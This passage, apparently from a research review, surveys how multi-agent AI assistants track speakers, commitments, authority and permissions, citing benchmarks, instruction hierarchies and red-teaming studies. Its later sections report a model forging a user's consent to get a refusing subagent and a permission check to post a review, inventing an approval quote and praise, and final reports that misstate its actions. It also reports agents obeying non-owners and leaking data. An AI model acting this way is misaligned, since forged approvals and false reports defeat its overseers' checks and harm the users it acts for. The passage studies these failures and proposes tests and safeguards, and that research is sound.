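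The cache contained Lambda's name throughout, and rewriting the card to state that "Participant Lambda" had the priority hardly changed the results. The signed message never caused the error, but it also contained less, only a short reflection on Lambda's choice.

Moving the same cache in front of Theta's own nearly eliminated the error in Qwen but not in Llama. Even in Qwen, the move didn't help the model match each priority to its owner. When asked for Lambda's priority, Theta answered correctly only 12.8% of the time after the move, down from 17.3%. It mostly gave the priority of a bystander mentioned on both cards.

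This setting is unusual, because most agents exchange text and have tags and message boundaries. The two models are small, the tasks are artificial, and at double weight Llama also lost 8 to 10 percentage points on general-knowledge questions. The 49% is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary agents mistake a partner's goal for their own. The experiment shows only that, in these two models, a name in the content is a very poor guide to whose information it is when the partner's information has no message or place of its own.

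The result also differs from echoing, where a customer agent that welcomes its partner to the hotel may still be able to tell which messages it wrote. Theta could no longer tell which instructions were its own. Its answers couldn't serve as a warning either, because at double weight Qwen reported an inserted memory in 96.1% of answers when the cache was Lambda's and in 93.9% when it was a copy of Theta's own. Xu recommends tracking a cache's source outside the model.

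### Role errors among other failures

Role errors look rare in broader surveys of multi-agent systems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in 1,642 records of such systems at work into 14 types, a scheme called MAST. Disobeying an assigned role made up 1.5% of the failures. But fixing a role problem in ChatDev, whose agents act as the staff of a software company, raised its success rate by 9.4%.

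The 1.5% is a share of failures, not of conversations, and it comes mostly from older models in teams with a common goal, so it doesn't contradict the much higher rates of echoing. Echoing is also easy to overlook in a survey of failures, because the agents usually finish the task. In the original study, 93.2% of conversations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for echoes only among those.

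A role error may also spread. *ATC* (2026) describes how other agents can accept an out-of-role message as a valid part of the shared history and build on it. In its pilot analysis, agents that strayed from their own role also tended to take over another agent's function, with a correlation of 0.76. The two measures overlap, however, because an agent that takes over another's function has also strayed from its own role.

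Some apparent role errors come from the software. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, classified 944 problem reports from 21 projects. Role issues made up 3.8%, problems in coordinating and running agents 22.0%, and memory and state problems 14.7%. Of the 36 role issues, 30 concerned how a system assigned or evaluated roles. In one, the process stopped because the system received insufficient compatibility scores for a role.

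The other six were wrong role labels in a log or chat history, even though the agents had run correctly. In AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems, the history labeled messages from an agent standing in for the user as coming from the assistant. Someone counting role errors from that history would wrongly blame the model. If the harness later sent the history back to a model, the wrong labels could cause that model to make a real role error.

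## Recording what each person in a group knows, wants and has promised

Even if the harness labels every message in the invoice channel correctly and the assistant never mistakes its own words for anyone else's, the assistant still has to work out what follows from who wrote each message. "I'm happy with the total" matters if Dana writes it, but means very little from Sam Lee, because Sam's company set the total. If Dana wants a weekly summary of unpaid invoices and Ortiz wants a daily one, his request doesn't replace hers, even if it came later. The right answer to "What do I still have to do?" also depends on who asks.

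A system built for one user can ignore these differences. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, describe what a group adds as one more input:

```
one user:  answer = f(question, memory)
group:     answer = f(question, asker, memory)
```

### Questions that depend on the asker

Their test, from May 2026, uses artificial workplace chats in technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. For each field, a program creates projects, topics, deadlines and people, and gives each person a role and a writing style. For each message, it picks an author and chooses between a new post, a reply and a message to a counterpart on another project. GPT-5 then writes the text. About a quarter of the replies disagree with an earlier point, about 5% of messages contain a deliberate mistake, and teams sometimes reverse their decisions. Each field has 30,000 messages, or about 2.7 million tokens,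 which is far too many for a one-million-token context window, so a system has to store the chat and search it.

The next table shows the six types of question, with invented examples from the invoice channel, and the percentage that each of four systems answered correctly. One system is keyword search using BM25, a standard method that ranks the original messages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The other three first process the chat with a language model. Mem0 extracts short facts, HippoRAG builds a network of entities, and Hindsight rewrites messages as notes.

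| Question type | Example | Keyword search | Mem0 | HippoRAG | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking scattered messages | Who ordered the work that invoice 114 covers? | 40.1 | 22.0 | 39.6 | 42.3 |
| Changed decisions | Is invoice 114 approved now? | 25.2 | 4.7 | 27.1 | 17.8 |
| Terms that depend on the asker | Has the token limit changed? | 14.2 | 11.3 | 30.2 | 37.7 |
| First-person references | What did I promise to check? | 40.8 | 20.4 | 42.9 | 40.8 |
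| Dates and times | What was due the Friday after the invoice came? | 54.9 | 16.7 | 29.6 | 54.9 |
| Facts nobody mentioned | What is the supplier's tax number? | 78.0 | 82.6 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| All questions | | 43.2 | 25.7 | 39.7 | 46.0 |

Hindsight had the best overall score, 46.0%, but did poorly on questions about changed decisions, where HippoRAG led with 27.1%. Hindsight also led, with 37.7%, on terms whose meaning depends on who is asking, such as "token", which means a piece of text to someone who builds language models and a login credential to someone who designs systems. A system that stores very little can do well on questions about facts nobody mentioned, because the right reply is that the chat doesn't contain the answer.

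These scores don't estimate how often such systems fail at work, because Yang and colleagues kept a question only if a baseline system that searched the chat had got it wrong. When the baseline got a question right, a model rewrote the question to make it harder. The comparison between systems is more informative, since this filter should, if anything, have counted against search, yet keyword search still beat four of the five memory systems tested. Keyword search also needed no language model to prepare its index, while building Hindsight's memory cost an average of $32 per field.

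Keyword search still beat the memory systems when newer models replaced GPT-4o-mini, the small and fairly old model that had built the memories. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-luna in *SPEAKERMEM-R1*. Keyword search scored 44.6% and 46.2%, while the three memory systems, Mem0, HippoRAG and A-Mem, all scored between 20% and 28%.

### What a memory system loses

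One question from the finance chats shows where the errors come from. A compliance officer asks whose agreement he needs on the formatting rules for a certain plan. The right answer is Finance and Data Engineering, as he had written himself.

Keyword search found his message. Hindsight had rewritten the message, but its note still linked his name to the request and the two teams, so it also led to the right answer. Mem0 had reduced several messages to the name of the project phase, and the model that answered the question guessed "Legal, Risk, and Reporting teams". A-Mem returned three posts by a colleague who had written a lot about the same subject, and the model gave no answer. HippoRAG found similar requests from other people, and the model combined their lists, adding quality assurance and the owners of the report templates.

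HippoRAG's answer shows the error the fourth prediction describes, in which statements by different speakers merge into one record. Mem0's shows a more ordinary loss of detail, and the overall scores don't separate the two. The scores do show that most errors happen before the model starts to answer. Excluding questions about facts nobody mentioned, the systems failed to find the right message for 41% to 79% of questions, and found it but answered wrongly for 7% to 24%. Questions containing terms whose meaning depends on the asker were the exception. Even when given the right message, the model usually answered fewer than 40% of them correctly.

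Yang and colleagues blame two assumptions that memory systems carry over from chats with one user. The first is that each user should have a separate store. This keeps strangers' data apart, but it also splits up related facts about colleagues. If Ortiz promises Dana he will check an invoice, and the system saves the promise only in his store, a search of Dana's store won't find it. The second is that when two statements conflict, the newer one should overwrite the older. This is sensible when one person changes their mind, but in the channel it would delete Dana's wish for a weekly summary as soon as Ortiz asked for a daily one.

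The evidence for this diagnosis is indirect, since the researchers didn't change one assumption at a time. Their questions about changes also concern reversed decisions, not preferences that two people hold at once. They attribute Mem0's very poor results on those questions to its keeping obsolete statements beside the new ones, which is the opposite of overwriting. A system has to track who made each statement and whether it is meant to replace an earlier one, because always overwriting would lose Dana's preference and never overwriting would lead the system to report her withdrawn approval as valid.

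### Separating the source from the owner

Zheng and colleagues designed SpeakerMem-R1, released in September 2026, to keep this information. Each record has a source, the person who provided the information, and an owner, the person it concerns. If Dana writes "Sam Ortiz has agreed to check invoice 114", the record would look roughly like this:

```
content:   agreed to check invoice 114
source:    Dana
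owner:     Sam Ortiz
scope:     person (the alternative is group)
state:     current
evidence:  Dana's message
```

Hamblin's separate commitment stores depend on the same distinction. SpeakerMem-R1 also keeps every original message with its author, time and channel. When something changes, the system adds a new record linked to the old one, so it can answer both "Is it approved?" and "Was it ever approved?"

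With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system scored 47.9% on GroupMemBench, 3.3 percentage points above the best competitor. It gained 12.4 points on *SocialMemBench* and 9.4 on EverMemBench, two other tests of group memory. Three of the nine question categories in *SocialMemBench* (2026) test attribution: who said something, who knows what about whom, and whether a group habit applies to a particular member.

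The gains depend on the model and the length of the chat. With GPT-5.6-luna, keyword search beat SpeakerMem-R1 on GroupMemBench, 46.2% to 42.7%. The chats in *SocialMemBench* are short enough to give to a model whole, which worked about as well as SpeakerMem-R1 with DeepSeek (69.4% against 69.2%) and better with GPT-5.6-luna (71.3% against 64.4%). A special memory may not be worth building when the whole history fits in the context window.

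Still, the design seems sound, because removing either the original messages or the labelled records lowered accuracy on all three tests. However, the system relies on being given a reliable list of members and the author of each message. Zheng and colleagues name aliases as an unsolved problem, and a channel with two people named Sam would be difficult for the same reason. On EverMemBench's questions about roles, SpeakerMem-R1 scored 43.9%, compared with 52.0% for EverOS, a rival system.

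All three tests mostly measure recall. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) objects that an assistant in a group also has to turn what it recalls into a single reply that suits everyone. For example, an assistant may remember that Dana wants weekly summaries and Ortiz wants daily ones, but it still has to decide what to post.

### Who has seen what

People seldom state what they know, so a listener has to infer it from what each person has seen. If Dana withdrew her approval of an invoice in a meeting that Ortiz missed, he may still believe it is approved. The assistant then has to record both the true state of the invoice and his mistaken belief about it.

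FANToM, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests this with conversations where some participants lack information that others have. The model has to work out who has access to a piece of information and who could answer a question about it. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) summarizes the results as showing that models did worse than people and relied on shortcuts. Under FANToM's strict score, a model solves a conversation only if it gets every type of question about it right. A model would fail if it correctly said that Ortiz hadn't heard about the withdrawal but then named him as someone who could explain it.

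Some of the difficulty seems to be ordinary state tracking. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) tested GPT-4o on FANToM and two similar benchmarks with a method that builds and checks an explicit record of the situation. The method closed most of the gap on individual questions. The result was weaker on the strict score, which depends on whether the answers are consistent with each other.

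More recent tests ask for more than separate answers. *OmniToM* (2026) has the model set out the beliefs in a story explicitly. Its example is a model that gets Bob's belief about a ball right but is wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. *SOTOPIA-TOM* tests whether agents can pass information to the right person and withhold sensitive information from others in the same conversation. In *PerspectiveGap* (2026), a model has to prepare instructions for several agents. One task tests whether it knows what each agent needs, and another whether it puts that into the instructions. The second ability matters more to a team, since a model could pass a quiz about Ortiz's beliefs and still forget to tell him about the withdrawal. (Lookbacks, described earlier, are one way that models handle such beliefs internally.)

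### Who can cancel a promise

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of commitments in group chat. A team member asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition is met, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Unrelated messages follow, and then somebody cancels the request. The researchers varied who cancelled it and how.

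They write a commitment as *c = ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩*, which means that agent *A* owes person *y* the action *α* once condition *φ* holds. The people who have standing, the right to release the agent from its promise, are:

```
St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c}
            ∪ {z : the operator's policy lets z release c}
```

Suppose the assistant has promised to send Ortiz the corrected invoice. Ortiz can cancel the promise, and so can anyone he has asked to decide for him. Another engineer can't, and a manager can only if the company's policy allows it. Whether a manager can cancel without such a policy is debatable, so Wei and colleagues left a manager's own cancellations out of the error rates when no policy was stated.

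An assistant can mistakenly carry out a promise after a valid cancellation, or drop one because someone with no right to cancel it said to. If it never dropped a promise, it would avoid the second error but always make the first, so a test has to measure both. The table gives the rates of both errors, in percent, when the assistant had no policy about who may cancel.

| Model | Drops a promise nobody cancelled | Acts after a valid cancellation | Drops it without asking, on the word of someone without standing | Acts when a bystander revives a cancelled request |
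|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 67 | 18 | 94 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 53 | 19 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 32 | 61 | 67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 | 4 | 64 | 72 |
| gpt-6-luna | 36 | 21 | 58 | 72 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17 | 0 | 28 | 8 |

The first column, a baseline for forgetting, shows that Llama mostly forgets its promises, so its 61% is weak evidence of whom it obeys. Part of the forgetting comes from one badly designed task, in which the assistant has to post an announcement but nobody tells it the text.

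Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma often acknowledged a cancellation and then ignored it. In one run, the assistant replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", then booked the room a few messages later. This supports the prediction that models keep treating withdrawn content as in force, at least for smaller models with reasoning switched off. Letting Gemma reason first cut the rate at which it ignored cancellations from 53% to 9%, but it then dropped more promises on the word of people with no standing to cancel them.

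The larger models' main error is accepting a cancellation from someone other than the person they made the promise to, apparently because they misjudge who can release them from it rather than because they merge their records of different people. When a colleague directly told gpt-6.1-sol to drop a promise it had made to somebody else, it did so in 83% of runs. But when the colleague only hinted that the task was unnecessary, it checked with the person it had made the promise to in 92% of runs, so it evidently distinguished the two people. Adding one sentence explaining who could release it from the promise reduced its overall rate of this error from 28% to 7%, and a paragraph of policy reduced it to 1%. The fourth prediction therefore fits the memory systems better than it fits a strong model with access to the whole conversation.

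Wei and colleagues then tested what a record of promises needs to contain. They gave the models a note that listed, after every message, what the assistant had promised and to whom. With this note, Gemma carried out cancelled promises in 74% of runs, up from 53% without it, because the note still listed the promise as open. When the note also recorded a valid cancellation, the rate fell to 32%.

Five of the models also kept their own ledger. Gemma's rate of acting on cancelled promises fell to 4%, but without a policy on who may cancel, the models recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs and then followed the wrong entry. The ledger and the policy worked best together. For gpt-6-luna, accuracy across all situations rose from 49% with the policy alone to 83% with both.

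The people in these chats follow a script, and the assistant's promise is always explicit. Real promises are often vaguer, and most are between people.

### Who took the task

Meeting assistants have to record such promises as action items, each with an owner. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested how often assistants name the right owner. The researchers work for Otter.ai, which makes a meeting notetaker. They generated 2,126 artificial meetings from a known set of people, projects and tasks, so they knew who owned each action item.

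With only the audio, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 named the right owner for 48.5% of tasks. Its own notes from earlier meetings raised this only to 50.4%, but slides, emails and samples of each person's voice raised it to 69.0%. A system built on Google's Gemini models scored 6.9% with only the audio and 63.0% with all the extra material. From audio alone, a system may tell which voice took on a task without knowing whose voice it is, which probably explains most of Gemini's low audio-only score.

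Recognizing voices is a problem in itself. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) paired each recording with an altered copy that differed only in who spoke one key sentence, which changed the right answer. When asked which statements came from the same person, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.2% of the originals right, but it got both recordings right in only 47.6% of pairs. It apparently relied on what people said as well as on their voices. Training an open model on such altered recordings raised its score on pairs from 8.6% to 70.8%. A correct transcript doesn't always solve the problem, at least for small, older models. In *M3-SLU*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B perfect transcripts divided by speaker. It correctly answered 95.8% of questions about what people had said, but only 57.9% of true-or-false questions about whether two statements came from the same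 person, where guessing gets 50%.

Wrong attributions are less frequent with written transcripts, but they are still common among the errors. In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues used a program to question three meeting assistants, focusing on the kinds of question they got wrong. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. Naming the wrong speaker was one of three types of error that together made up more than 60% of the failures. Ordinary users would see fewer failures, since this search found about two and a half times as many as random questions did.

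A company's records can also end up with the wrong owner for a task after the meeting. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes agents that had to assign work in business software. One invented a user ID for an employee, Helen Zhou, so the assignment never changed. Another reported updating the assignment, but the field was still the same.

Common automatic scores for summaries may not reveal such mistakes. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that two of them, BERTScore and ROUGE-2, penalize a harmless paraphrase more than a statement attributed to the wrong speaker. For example, the incorrect summary "Sam Lee will check the invoice" differs from the correct one by a single word. However, *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that a model can correct some of a transcript's wrong speaker labels when it writes the summary.

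There is very little evidence on whether systems can tell accepting a task from proposing it. *OSynth* checks the task owner's name, but its score doesn't distinguish a person who volunteered from one a colleague suggested. The program that writes GroupMemBench's chats keeps a list of pending commitments, but none of the benchmark's six question types is about them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise what they can't deliver, but only in single exchanges, so it doesn't test whether they can track who in a group owes what.

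Suppose Dana writes, "Someone should call the supplier. Sam Ortiz, maybe?" and Ortiz replies, "Good idea." He has agreed that someone should call, and perhaps that he should, but he hasn't clearly promised to do it. If the assistant records "Sam Ortiz to call the supplier", Dana will stop looking for someone to make the call, and Ortiz may not know that he is expected to make it.

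## Tracking who may give instructions and who has permission

Somebody will probably notice within a few days if the assistant gives a task to the wrong colleague, but if it obeys the wrong person, it may pay an invoice that Dana has stopped. It therefore needs a rule about whose instructions count and has to apply it to the right people, perhaps hundreds of messages after learning who they are.

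### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI sets out its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, and that when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the levels since September 2025 have been, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes guidelines as defaults that users or developers can change.

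This order puts all users at the same level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the version from early 2025, explains that within a level, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and if that doesn't settle a conflict, later instructions override earlier ones. That works well when one person changes their mind. In the invoice channel, however, it would let Sam Lee overrule Dana by writing "Please pay it today" after she had withdrawn her approval, because both messages have the user tag. The developer can prevent this by stating that only Dana may approve payments, since a developer's instruction outranks both messages.

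The first Model Spec, from 2024, told models to treat instructions in quoted text, files and tool outputs as information, not orders, as thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In October 2025, OpenAI added that a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, if Dana asks the assistant to follow the company's payment checklist, the steps in the checklist carry her authority, but a line in the supplier's invoice that reads "pay immediately" does not.

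Anthropic trains Claude toward the values in a document it calls a constitution, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 lists three kinds of principal, or party that can instruct Claude: Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses and developers who build on Claude) and users. Claude should trust them roughly in that order, but operators can't turn it against its users' basic interests. What kind of principal a party is depends on its role in the conversation, so another AI agent can be a user. Documents, tool results and people outside these roles have no authority of their own.

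The constitution also lets an operator give one user authority over a project's design and another authority over its budget, as in an ordinary organization. An agent that lacks the authority to approve something can only report that somebody else approved it. By the same reasoning, an assistant told "Sam says it's fine" should treat this as a report and check it before paying.

Recent Claude models follow the rule about documents fairly well. On a benchmark that hides instructions in material an agent reads, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. For most other companies' leading models, the rate after 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%. Safety filters passed 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs to older Claude models, but this made little difference to the result. People are harder to judge than documents, because some of them do have authority.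 In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than the earlier Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify.

### Several users with different authority

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well models apply such rules to groups. (They are a different team from the one behind GroupMemBench.) Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, treats each user as a principal with their own aims, and describes the assistant's task as choosing an action *a*:

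```
maximize     w_1·U_1(a) + w_2·U_2(a) + … + w_N·U_N(a)
subject to   a ∈ F(C_share, Π)
```

*U_i* measures how well the action serves user *i*, given their authority and private information, and *w_i* is the weight that someone outside the model has assigned to that user. *F* is the set of actions that the policy *Π* allows, given the shared information *C_share*. The policy can forbid satisfying a lower-ranking request instead of a conflicting higher-ranking one, or showing information to someone who isn't authorized to see it. Because these are limits, not weights, no benefit to Sam Lee can justify a payment that the policy forbids.

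A model for one user has only one *U* to consider, and most examples in the usual training data have a single user role. Training on human preferences then typically gives each answer a single score, which merges what different people might want. A chat format could in principle have a separate tag for each person, but the interfaces in this study didn't, so the researchers put everyone's messages under the user tag, with the names in the text. They marked the names with a sentence ("Dana says"), a colon, or tags, and the choice barely affected access-control scores.

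The benchmark has three scenarios, each with its own measures.

In a test of conflicting instructions, between 2 and 10 users make requests, and a higher-ranking user's request prevails in a conflict. In one part, the model lists the requests it accepts and is scored by F1, a measure also used in coreference research. If three of four requests are valid, and the model accepts two of them plus the invalid one, it scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 67%. In the other part, the model has to carry out the requests, and a program checks constraints such as a 100-word limit.

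*Access to restricted information.* The model guards a resource such as a salary database and has a list of the people who may see it. People not on the list also ask for it, and some falsely claim to be authorized. Privacy is the share of unauthorized users whom the model refuses, and utility is the share of authorized users who get the information they ask for.

In the meeting-arranging task, the model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend. In half of the 216 cases, people state their availability at the start, and in the other half, the model has to ask for it.

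Another model plays the users in the last two scenarios. The table gives results for four of the 26 models tested, in percent.

| Model | Selects valid requests | Carries them out | Privacy | Utility | Meeting arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
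| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the highest average of the 26 models, at 90.5. The highest among the closed models was Claude Sonnet 5, at 87.0.

Even strong models become less accurate when their users disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied 94.2% of the constraints when users agreed and 86.8% when they disagreed. GLM-5.3's score fell less, from 94.2% to 91.2%.

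GPT-5.6 Sol almost never showed restricted information to the wrong person, but it also failed to give it to about four in ten of the people entitled to it. In the invoice channel, it would keep the bank details from Sam Lee and often from Dana too. GLM-5.3 scored above 90 on both measures, so a model can protect restricted information without often withholding it from people entitled to it.

### Confused about people, or too ready to share

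We can't tell from these scores whether a model has mixed up the users. Yang and colleagues ran several controls that help answer this, but only on older models.

In the meeting control, a single organizer answered for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints. All four models did better by 15 to 32 percentage points. With availability stated at the start, for example, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 94.4%. Yang and colleagues conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. But part of the gain may arise because the organizer only reads from the calendars, while separate participants also bargain. Replacing the model that played the participants lowered success by 3 to 28 points, so the absolute rates depend on which model plays them.

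Sometimes a model evidently has the information it needs but doesn't use it. In one conversation, a participant named Rupert said that Wednesday at 10:30 was impossible for him. Llama-3-70B, an old model, replied that it understood his constraints and that Wednesday at 10:30 worked for him too.

When GPT-5.2 controlled access to information for everyone together, it served 60.3% of authorized users and leaked nothing. When it dealt with one person at a time, it served 99.5% of authorized users but leaked restricted information in 32% of the conversations with unauthorized people. It distinguished authorized from unauthorized users in both settings, but shared information more readily with both when it dealt with them individually.

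A similar shift may explain what happens in longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also has published utility scores, privacy fell from 98.6 to 77.8, while utility in the same conversations rose slightly, from 94.7 to 96.7. If the model had lost track of who was on the list, it should also have started refusing some authorized people. It probably began sharing more readily with everyone, though more rounds also give everyone more chances to ask.

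The falling privacy scores don't confirm the prediction that recent and prominent parties displace distant ones. The list of authorized people is farther away in each round, so recent speakers displacing them could explain a decline. But privacy usually fell fastest in the first six rounds and then leveled off, and in Sonnet 4.5 the people on the list kept their access.

Prominence affected one model. When the researchers gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models to ignore the titles, three of the four models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 63.6% of the constraints, down from 70.3%, apparently because it still gave some weight to seniority. Laddha and colleagues' results on recency differed between model families. Neither study varied the distance between a grant of authority and its use over hundreds of messages, so the prediction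 is still largely untested for long histories.

### Written policies and filters

Yang and colleagues also tried two remedies for conflicting instructions. The first was a policy text that listed each user's verified identity, role and authority and explained how to resolve conflicts. The second was a gate outside the model that let through only requests from the users with the highest authority. The table shows how much each remedy changed the share of constraints satisfied, in percentage points. The first row is a control in which the model received only one top-ranking user's request at a time.

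| Change | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One top-ranking user alone | −7.1 | +0.3 | +5.8 | +11.0 |
| Policy text | −5.8 | +3.4 | −4.0 | +7.3 |
| Gate | Not tested | Not tested | +15.3 | −5.2 |

Chance could explain both changes for GPT-5.2, the policy text's effect on GPT-4o-mini, and the gate's effect on Qwen. The policy text clearly helped one model and hurt another. The gate had a clear effect only on GPT-4o-mini, and it isn't practical in this form because it is given the correct answer about whose requests matter. Yang and colleagues suggest that filtering out the other requests can also remove context the model needs.

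In the control, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only one user to obey and still missed about a third of the constraints, so confusion between users can't have caused most of its errors. Removing the other users did help the two smaller models.

Policy text worked much better for gpt-6.1-sol in Wei and colleagues' study of promises than it did in Muses-Bench, but gpt-6.1-sol is a newer model, and the policy only determined who could cancel a promise. In Muses-Bench, a model had to apply the policy to as many as 10 people and then satisfy every constraint in the remaining requests.

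### Owners, strangers and shared channels

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents and looked for ways to make them fail. The agents had their own email accounts, files and command lines. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner, but could reach the agent by email or through Discord, a chat service. Four agents used the open model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

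The agents sometimes followed instructions from non-owners and disclosed sensitive information. Shapira and colleagues say the agents repeatedly failed to represent people's intentions, authority and ownership correctly. The researchers also judge that the agents could handle small tasks alone but couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owner.

The agents could record whom they served in a user profile and a set of operating instructions, which the harness inserted into the model's input on every turn. However, an agent could rewrite these files during a conversation, so the record was only as reliable as the agent's judgment about whose requests to write down. The name displayed beside a message also did not prove that its sender had the owner's authority.

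An agent with several channels also has to remember who can read each one. Suppose Dana asks the invoice assistant for bank details she is allowed to see. If it replies in the team channel instead of privately, Sam Lee can read them too. To prevent this, the assistant needs a list of each channel's readers as well as a record of each person's permissions, and it must update the list as people join and leave.

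These case studies show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. The researchers were trying to make the agents fail, and they also report attempts that didn't work, including one in which an agent refused to help fake an email. Both models are now several releases old.

### Approvals that nobody gave

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a different problem, in which the model overstates what a user has allowed. While monitoring its staff's use of its models, Anthropic found cases where Fable 5.1 did this while trying to get around restrictions that blocked a task. They occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Most completions don't involve a question of permission, so the rate must be higher among those that do, but the card doesn't give that rate.

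In one case, a user told Fable 5.1 to post a code review. The model passed the job to a subagent, a second copy of a model working under the first, and the subagent refused to post unless the user told it to directly. Fable 5.1 reasoned that the subagent had refused because "a peer's message isn't consent", and that an instruction in the opening user prompt might be taken as the user's own. It then started another subagent with a message that named the user as its sender and said the user had written the comments personally and didn't want to confirm again. The user had written only "post". A permission check blocked the command.

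In another case, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval to delete a job, which would have freed computing power for an experiment. It quoted the user as writing "Bypass limit for deletes please," but the user had never written that. Anthropic adds that the model had mentioned deleting the job before it received the user's approval message, so the user may have given some approval, but not in those words.

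In a third case, the model had to count consecutive alerts that had received no human response. It invented a user, reported that the user had written "well done Claude!", and reset the counter, with no obvious gain to itself. Anthropic lists this among erratic behaviors that occurred in fewer than 0.001% of completions.

Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 gets around restrictions less often than the earlier Mythos 5 did. Fable 5.1 may distort users' intentions slightly more often when it instructs subagents, although changes to Anthropic's instructions and safeguards could explain the difference. Anthropic's automated tests include few very long tasks and few situations with several agents, the conditions in which permissions should be hardest to track.

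### Lost track, disobeyed or misreported

An agent that acts on an approval nobody gave may have lost track of who approved what. It may also have known that it lacked permission and gone ahead anyway. Or it may have known who approved what and given a false account to a user, another agent or a permission check. The last two can occur together, as they apparently did with the code review. Fable 5.1's reasoning shows it understood why the subagent wanted the user's own words, and it then wrote those words itself.

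The invented praise looks more like a tracking error, similar to the user messages that Claude Code sometimes makes up. The invented quotation is harder to classify because the model might have made up an approval it needed, or it might have mixed up its own plans with the user's messages.

Models also give false accounts of their actions when nobody disputes the permission. Some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied said they had deleted confidential data that was still accessible. Anthropic reports that in 0.18% of runs on a set of Mythos 5.1's training tasks, the model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. Anthropic also examined the model's internal states and found signs of knowing fabrication.

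A controlled experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the invoice assistant can delete old records only after quoting Dana's approval. She gave that approval many messages earlier in half the runs and didn't give it in the other half. The next table shows what each explanation predicts when the assistant invents a quotation.

| Test | Lost track | Knew and disobeyed | Misreported |
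|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a copy of the model, just before it acts, what Dana approved | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| Repeat Dana's actual messages just before it acts | Inventions mostly stop | Inventions continue | Inventions continue |
| Make the deletion useless for the task | Inventions continue | Inventions mostly stop | Depends on the purpose of the false account |
| Compare its actions with its permissions | Some exceed them | Some exceed them | All may be within them |

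The runs in which Dana did give approval also help show whether a model invents approvals because it loses track or because doing so lets it finish its task. If it loses track, it should sometimes overlook Dana's approval too, which would not help it finish the task.

In the first test, the question may prompt the model to look up something it wasn't using when it acted, so a correct answer would show only that the information was available. In open models, researchers could determine whether the model used it through activation patching, by replacing the vectors that identify who gave the approval and checking whether the action changes. Written reasoning is weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 can control what appears in its reasoning more reliably than most earlier Claude models, so the absence of an incriminating sentence tells us little.

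A model may also remember every message correctly but still misunderstand the rule, as gpt-6.1-sol apparently did when it let the wrong people cancel promises. The experiment should therefore state the rule in full in every run.

Preventing the deletion is easier than explaining it. A permission check that searched Dana's own messages for the quoted approval would have found no match and blocked the deletion, whatever led the model to attempt it.

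## What survives when the history is summarised or stored

The software keeps all of Dana's messages, so a permission check can search them. The model often has much less to work from, especially after compaction. Dana's withdrawal may still be stored, but it can't stop the assistant from paying unless the shortened history mentions it or the assistant looks it up.

### Compaction step by step

The harness begins with a length check. If *H* is the history, *L* is the largest input the model accepts and *α* is a fraction that the developer chooses, the harness compacts when:

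```
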